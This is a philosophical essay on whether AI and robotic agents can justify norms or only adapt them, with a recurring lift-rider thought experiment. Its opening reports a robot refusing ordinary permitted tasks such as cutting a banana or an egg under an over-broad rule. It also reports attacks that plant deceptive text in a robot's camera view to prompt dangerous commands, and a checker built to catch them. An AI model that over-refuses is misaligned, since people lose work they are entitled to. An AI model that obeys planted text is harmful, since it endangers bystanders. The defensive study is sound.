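Sermanet and colleagues argue for rules that people can read and edit. Different models have learned different things, so a shared constitution gives them a common standard. People can also adapt it to a particular place. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever someone comes near, whereas a hospital needs robots that can work close to people. If something goes wrong, the robot can cite the rule it applied. Similarly, Constant and colleagues argue that if their car caused a crash while making way for an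 ambulance, people could at least understand why it had moved.

These advantages depend on people reading the rules, and the constitution with the highest average score is about as long as a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues recognise that this is too long for people to analyse easily. Using a shorter constitution seems to sacrifice fairly little, though, since the 32 rules from science fiction are about one twenty-fourth as long and score only two percentage points lower.

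A more serious difficulty is that a model has to interpret even a short, sensible rule. In one live demonstration, the system refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. In another, it objected to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the banana as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. In either case, a person can edit the rule's wording afterward, but the model's interpretation comes from its weights, which nobody can edit in the same way.

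Someone might also get around a rule without changing it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes attacks in which people place deceptive text where a robot's camera will see it. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks each command before the robot carries it out. They tested this checker on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the main model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. The checker caught five without a constitution or special prompting, and all seven with some constitutions or with careful prompting alone. The test is very small and assumes that nobody has tampered with the checker.

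Other designs leave the norms to people but give the robot more to do in applying them. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) turns human safety norms into rules that a program can trigger and check. The aim is an agent that removes a hazard and carries on with its task instead of refusing to act. For example, it would turn off a running tap before finishing the washing-up.

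If a robot's owner deletes the rule that stopped it from cutting bananas, she has revised a norm, because she treated the uncut banana as a reason to change it. The robot's standard has changed only as a thermostat's does when someone turns the dial. Even without the power to edit its own rules, the robot could play a larger part by reporting that the rule was preventing it from making a fruit salad and that nobody was in danger, then leaving the decision to her. ASIMOV-Agentic tests a similar behavior when it measures whether a model asks for help, which the model is supposed to do when it is uncertain. A robot that confidently classified bananas as fragile would therefore have no reason to ask.

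## Whether such an agent can justify a norm

A robot that tells its owner that a rule is stopping it from making a fruit salad, and that nobody is in danger, has given her a reason to change the rule. A sceptic could reply that the reason is hers alone. An agent that only fits its model to the world can pass on useful information about a norm, the sceptic thinks, but it can't justify one:

1. To justify a norm, an agent must have a reason that bears on whether the norm is correct.
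2. An agent that minimises free energy changes a norm only because the change improves the fit between its model and what it meets.
3. Better fit is no reason to think that a norm is correct.
4. Such an agent therefore adapts its norms but never justifies them.

### When better fit is a reason

Premise 1 is nearly a definition, and it requires less than it may seem to. An agent can have a reason without being able to state it, and a norm can be correct without being correct everywhere. For example, driving on the right is correct in France because everyone else there does it.

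Premise 2 depends on the words "only because". Schmidt and Rakoczy write that norms move people by giving them reasons, not by acting as causes. The sceptic relies on a similar contrast and treats the reduction of free energy as a cause that leaves no room for reasons. But one event can have both kinds of explanation. When someone types 7 + 5 into a calculator, it displays 12 because of electric currents in the circuit and also because 12 is the sum. The free energy principle covers so many systems that a mathematician who finds a mistake in her proof presumably lowers her free energy too, but she still changes her mind because of the mistake.

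This reply allows that an agent could respond to reasons, but it doesn't show that any particular agent does. The calculator gets sums right because engineers built it to. We still need to know what would make an agent's norms change when something counts against them.

Premise 3 is false for any norm that an agent holds for the sake of something else. If the newcomer in the lift keeps her distance only for other people's comfort, better forecasts of how they feel can be a reason to relax the rule. Premise 3 is also false for pure conventions, since the point of driving on the right is to do what other drivers expect.

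It is much more plausible for a norm that serves no further purpose of this kind. Suppose the residents of an apartment block shut the newest tenant in the lift overnight on the first of every month, and have done so 480 times over forty years. Someone who started with no opinion and learned by counting would give a probability of 481/482 to their doing it again next month, so the surprise if they did would be about 0.002 nats. If they let the tenant sleep in her own bed, the surprise would be 6.2 nats. The custom is cruel even though it fits the residents' expectations almost perfectly.

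Railton distinguished a mountain biker's predictions from her standard for a good ride, which philosophers call a difference in direction of fit. The 480 nights are excellent evidence for the residents' prediction but no evidence for their standard.

A defender of active inference could argue that the custom fits badly for the tenant, who spends the night frightened and far from her preferred bodily states. But her fear gives the other residents a reason to revise the custom only if their own models include a preference that neighbours come to no harm. If they have that preference, the custom goes against it on the first of every month, and they can revise the custom much as the pupils did when they saw classmates going hungry. But if they learned their preferences from what they observed, then after forty years of the custom they will have come to prefer that tenants be frightened.

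So the argument succeeds against an agent whose expectations are the only standard for its norms, but not against every agent that minimises free energy, because such an agent may also have a standard that its expectations must meet.

### Commitments that others can challenge

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that saying someone knows there is an outbreak does more than describe her state of mind. It also places her in the "space of reasons", where other people have a right to ask for her reasons and she can justify what she says.

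Robert Brandom turned this idea into a theory of conversation. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, he describes talking as "deontic scorekeeping". Each speaker keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to, and a remark's significance is how it changes this score.

Suppose the newcomer tells the other riders that there is an outbreak in the building. They now count her as committed to this claim and to whatever follows from it, such as that someone in the building is ill. They can also ask what entitles her to say it, and she can cite the notice in the lobby. If the man by the door points out that the notice is a month old, she loses her entitlement and has to find better evidence or withdraw the claim.

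Two commitments are incompatible if holding one rules out entitlement to the other. If the newcomer says that nobody should put strangers at risk during an outbreak, and also that she may stand wherever she likes, she cannot be entitled to both, whether or not she has noticed the conflict. The other riders can therefore hold her to what she said yesterday even if her sense of the right distance has shifted overnight. When she learned her preferences by counting in the lift model, she had made no commitment that they could hold her to.

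A visitor could use incompatibility to challenge the residents. He might ask whether their employers may lock them in at work. If they say that no one may hold a person against her will, they cannot also be entitled to their custom of locking up tenants, however predictable it is. The method's weakness is that it does not determine which commitment they should give up. They could abandon the custom or decide that the principle doesn't protect tenants.

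Young children seem able to make challenges of this kind. Railton cites research in which three- and four-year-olds often follow an adult's arbitrary rule if it is harmless but refuse to follow a harmful one, even when the adult disapproves. When asked why, they talk about preventing harm or unfairness. Children who only predicted what adults expect, and wanted to avoid punishment, would have no reason to treat the two rules differently.

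### Why the reasons can't all be rules

Brandom argues that people who challenge one another cannot have a complete set of explicit rules to appeal to. A rider can misapply the rule "keep your distance during an outbreak" by treating three colds as an outbreak. A further rule could define an outbreak as ten cases in a week, but she can misapply this too, by counting the same patient twice. If every correct application needed another rule to make it correct, she would need infinitely many rules before she could follow one. Some applications must therefore be correct or incorrect without a further rule to make them so.

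Sellars made the same point about language. If a child could learn to speak only by obeying rules for using words, she would already need a language to understand the rules. The robot that would not cut a banana shows what can happen when an agent has a rule about fragile items but not the background that people bring to it.

We cannot end the regress by defining the correct application as whatever people usually do, because any run of past behaviour fits many patterns. Riders who have kept apart in every outbreak so far have conformed to both "keep apart in outbreaks" and "keep apart in outbreaks until 2030". Hohwy raises the same puzzle about the system that may have meant dog-or-sheep. He ends his regress by identifying rule-following with existing, while Brandom ends his with norms implicit in how people treat one another's conduct, for instance when they correct or excuse a rider.

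Brandom accepts that people can correct someone wrongly, so he does not reduce norms to facts about who disapproves of whom. His account is therefore hard to refute with examples such as the residents, who all approve of something wrong. For the same reason, he cannot explain how to build a norm from things that are not already normative, which is what many active inference theorists and enactivists hoped to do.

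Some philosophers doubt that Brandom's basic concepts, commitment and entitlement, are normative enough. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, rejects his comparison of them to obligation and permission, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. In the lift, for example, a rider who says that the outbreak is over commits herself to the claim that it is safe to stand close. But if the outbreak is not over, she has no obligation to believe that it is safe, and she ought to take back what she said.

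### Does a skilled person act for reasons?

A rider who steps back from a stranger usually says nothing and doesn't consciously think about it. Brandom's scorekeepers could ask her for a reason afterwards, but that wouldn't settle whether she had one when she moved. Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell disagreed about cases like this for years.

McDowell holds that adult human perception and action are conceptual throughout. He means that what people perceive is available for them to think about, and so can give them reasons, even when they aren't thinking about what they're doing. Dreyfus replies in *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007) that people absorbed in a skill respond to the situation in a way that is neither conceptual nor rational. He accepts that monitoring one's own actions helps with learning and solving problems, but thinks it reduces an expert's performance to competence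 at best.

Dreyfus's best-known example is the baseball infielder Chuck Knoblauch, whose throwing got worse once he began to attend to its mechanics. Dreyfus infers that thinking introduced a different kind of content. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward (2025) sides with McDowell, who can say that Knoblauch's experience had the same structure all along and that reflecting on it mid-throw did the damage. Ward compares such experience to food, which has to be edible but does not have to be eaten.

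The Knoblauch example may also be weaker than either side assumed. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a book about the debate, reports Barbara Montero's objection that Knoblauch never said thinking about his throws caused the problem. Montero, who draws on her own experience as a ballet dancer, also describes dancers who deliberate about how to respond to the music and whisper instructions to themselves while performing.

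McDowell has more trouble with the reasons that experts give. Knoblauch could have said that he was throwing to first base to get a runner out, but this does not explain why he released the ball exactly when he did, and he might have made up a fuller explanation afterwards. The review mentions cricket batsmen who believed, and strongly felt, that they kept their eye on the ball, although experiments showed that they did not. A rider who says that she stepped back because she was crowding someone could be sincerely mistaken in the same way.

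Ward argues that Dreyfus faces a worse difficulty, which he calls the conversion problem. If reflection cannot take up the structure of the rider's response to the stranger, it is hard to see how that response could support her later judgment that she was too close. Ward adds that Dreyfus would then have no basis for describing absorbed skill. The batsmen suggest a partial answer, because researchers can find out from the outside what guides a stroke. But these findings give the researchers a reason to describe the stroke in a certain way, and do not explain how the batsman's own experience gives him one.

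On Ward's view, learning to give and ask for reasons changes a person's skills rather than adding a separate ability. When he and Nelly the dog leap for a frisbee, they respond to the situation in much the same way, but only he could ask whether catching it is a good idea. Ward attributes this difference to growing up in a culture.

This seems right about people, but the capacity to reflect is not enough to answer Dreyfus. His account would still fit a rider who could reflect on her distance whenever she liked but whose reflections never affected where she stood. Reflection also has to affect the skill. The review suggests that it often does, since analysis during training shapes what performers notice later. It also cites evidence that very experienced pilots analyse situations more than less experienced ones, which helps them respond quickly when something goes wrong.

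### Giving reasons as a further skill

Defenders of situated normativity began with unreflective reactions, such as the architect's discontent with a door. They have since tried to connect these reactions to justification by arguing that reflecting, correcting and giving reasons are also skills that people exercise in particular situations.

They start with language, arguing that words often help to form a thought rather than report one that was already complete. They cite a patient who had lost the use of colour words and could sort colour samples only slowly, by comparing them in pairs, because the groups no longer stood out for him. Similarly, when one architect says "higher" to another who is adjusting a model, she is taking part in the design rather than describing her feelings about it from outside. Both architects can now examine her discontent, disagree about it, try alternatives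 and settle on a door that neither had in mind.

They then apply this to explicit rules. Suppose a family agrees not to use phones at dinner. The rule makes sense only because people have been using phones at dinner. To follow it, the family has to recognise what counts as using a phone, such as whether looking up a recipe does. This takes the same feel for the situation as keeping a suitable distance from others in a lift. Once the family has stated the rule, its members notice phones more and can enforce it with a glance.

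People also use rules to hold one another to account, which is different from following them. A driver who keeps right out of habit but cannot state the rule can still drive well. If an oncoming driver hit him, he could get angry, but he could not cite the rule to establish who was at fault. An English visitor to Mexico City concluded that a red light did not determine whether drivers there stopped. They could cite it after a crash to settle who was to blame, though the other driver might dispute that the rule applied.

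This is a convincing account of how people apply and cite rules, and it means that an embodied agent would not need a wholly separate faculty of reason. It is harder to explain in the same way how someone judges the practice itself. On this account, whatever satisfies a person who is well attuned to a practice is generally correct within it. The residents of the apartment block are perfectly attuned to theirs. One of them might become very good at giving reasons within it, such as why a tenant with a fever should be excused or which of two tenants arrived last, and all his reasons would help to keep the custom going. Defenders correctly say that people renegotiate their standards as they talk, but this can make a custom crueller as easily as kinder.

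The continuity could also break because reasons apply to more situations than habits do. "Infection passes between people at close quarters" applies to buses, waiting rooms and choirs as well as lifts, while a feel for lifts may not help in a choir. Ward raises a related objection to views on which reasoning is only more skill of the same kind. He argues that someone who shuffles abacus beads correctly understands the mathematics only if she grasps how the steps support one another and could reconsider them if necessary. This grasp could be called a skill too, but an unusual one, since exercising it means letting a consideration from one practice count against another.

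### Judging a norm by standards one does not have yet

If the residents already believe that nobody should hold a person against her will, they can use that belief to reject their custom. The violinist considering giving up music for medicine, however, does not yet have a standard for judging that choice.

Elijah Millgram thinks experience can teach people what matters as well as what the facts are. In *Practical Induction* (1997), he argues against the view that all practical reasoning consists of finding means to ends people already have. Someone who entered unfamiliar surroundings with a fixed set of ends would do badly, because she could not have formed suitable desires about things she had never met. She can instead learn from experience which things are worth doing, and generalise from those judgments to decide what to aim at in new cases. Pleasure and displeasure serve as something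 like observations.

Suppose the violinist volunteers at a hospital for a summer. Evening after evening, she finds that sitting with frightened patients matters more to her than the rehearsals she is missing. She concludes that this kind of work is worth a large part of her life. Her old norms did not imply this conclusion, but what she felt with the patients is evidence for it. Railton helps explain how a feeling could be evidence. Fear, for example, can represent a danger more or less accurately and also move someone to act.

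This is a clear improvement on agents that come to prefer whatever they encounter most often. The violinist does not conclude that the hospital car park is what matters, even if she has spent far more hours there than at bedsides.

However, practical induction can also support terrible conclusions. If the rider who likes to unsettle strangers has enjoyed ten rides, he seems to have good grounds for an eleventh. Millgram can reply that observations of value are fallible, like other observations, and that further experience can correct them. A resident who spent a night in the lift might well change her mind about the custom. But she would first have to treat her fear as evidence about the custom, and not just about what it is like to be subjected to it. Induction from what she has enjoyed and disliked does not require her to do that.

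*Aspiration* (Agnes Callard, 2018) discusses people who set out to acquire a value before experience has shown it to them. One example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love music that she now finds dull. She can't fully state her reason, because it is the value of the music, which she can't hear yet. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic". They have one side that appeals to the student as she is now, which might be a good grade, and another that is the value she hopes to grasp.

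The student wants more than the grade, because she would be disappointed to get one without hearing anything new in the music. She treats her present understanding as defective and tries to improve it. Similarly, the violinist could count her impatience with a patient as a failing by the standards of the doctor she wants to become, although she only partly understands those standards. This comes very close to commitment to a norm she has not finished acquiring.

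But people can aspire to the wrong things. Suppose the tenant survives her night in the lift and the residents invite her to help with the next one. She vaguely senses that the custom means something to them that she has not yet grasped, so she joins in, at first only to please them. After a year, she understands it as they do and is glad that she persisted. Her progress may feel just like the music student's. Callard could say that the tenant has learned no value because the custom has none, but neither woman can use that distinction to decide whether to start.

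It would help them more to know how the residents treat people who question the custom. If the residents punish doubters, the tenant has much less reason to trust what she comes to feel about the custom. A good music teacher, by contrast, lets a student say that a symphony is dull, and then asks her to listen for something in particular. Practical induction needs a similar safeguard, since a rider who enjoys frightening people is unlikely to find fault with his evidence on his own. Both accounts therefore seem to need something like Brandom's challenges from other people.

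### Telling the three riders apart

Three lift riders used to stand 50 centimetres from strangers and now stand 77. One rider's distance drifted while the lifts were empty, another gave in to a guard, and the third revised her norm when she learned about infection. If researchers could not ask the riders what had happened, how much could they find out by experiment?

Simple mechanisms can produce all three changes. Suppose the rider who drifted starts with a standard of 50 centimetres, and each ride moves it 5 per cent of the way towards the distance she meets. If strangers in the empty lifts stood 80 centimetres away, her standard reaches 77 after 45 rides. The rider who yielded keeps her standard at 50 and adds 27 while the guard is on duty. The rider who revised adds up to 30 centimetres, in proportion to her confidence that infection passes at close quarters. She is 90 per cent confident,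 so she adds 27.

Even undoing the change may not separate drift from revision. If the news about infection turns out to be wrong, and the reviser's confidence falls to 10 per cent, she will stand 53 centimetres away. If crowding brings the usual distance back to 50, the drifter will also be at 53 after another 45 rides. Researchers who only compared the two riders before and after would see the same thing. They have to change the news while keeping the rides the same, and they learn more if the news is specific:

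| Test | Rider who drifted | Rider who yielded | Rider who revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors find that the infection spreads through lift buttons, not the air | No change | No change while the guard is there | Stands closer and presses the button with her sleeve |
| She takes a bus, with no guard and plenty of room | Stands where she always has on buses | Stands where she always has on buses | Keeps further away than she used to |
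| She learns that a man she used to stand beside was frail | Feels sorry for him | Feels sorry for him | Also regrets having stood so close |

None of these results would be conclusive alone. A rider who has revised her norm may not think of the bus, and anyone can express regret. The button test is the most useful because it also checks the reasons people give. If the rider who drifted says she keeps her distance because of infection, but news about the buttons does not affect where she stands, her explanation was probably a reconstruction, like the batsmen's belief about the ball. To separate yielding from revision, researchers could copy the studies of children and make approval conflict with the reason. A rider who keeps her distance while the others laugh at her for it is not just giving in to pressure.

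In a simulated agent, researchers can go further and change the mechanism directly. They could set the agent's confidence about infection to 10 per cent and see whether it moves closer. But this would show only that the agent's confidence about infection affects its behaviour. The simulated car's response to a siren depended on a similar link, even though the car didn't revise anything.

A better experiment would remove the agent's concern for other people's health before it learns about infection. If the agent still adopts the greater distance, the concern played no part in the change, and the agent may only have copied others or linked the word "infection" with standing apart. If it keeps its old distance while an intact copy adopts the greater one, the intact copy changed its norm because of the risk to others. Researchers should also check whether the intact copy reassesses its earlier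 rides by the new standard, and whether doing so affects what it does next, such as warning someone it stood beside last week.

An agent could pass all of these tests with a bad norm. A resident who discovers that most tenants sleep through their night in the lift might regret his leniency and extend the stay to two nights because one no longer frightens them. He has revised his norm for a reason, but to show that the reason is bad, someone has to challenge what he wants the custom to achieve.

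A real change in a norm will often have several causes. Dismissing the guard might reduce a rider's distance by 8 centimetres, correcting the news about infection by another 15, and months of crowding by the last 4. Researchers could then estimate how much of the change was due to pressure, to reasons and to drift. The shares would not always add up so neatly, because one cause can depend on another. For example, the guard's shouting may have made the rider stop and read the notice.
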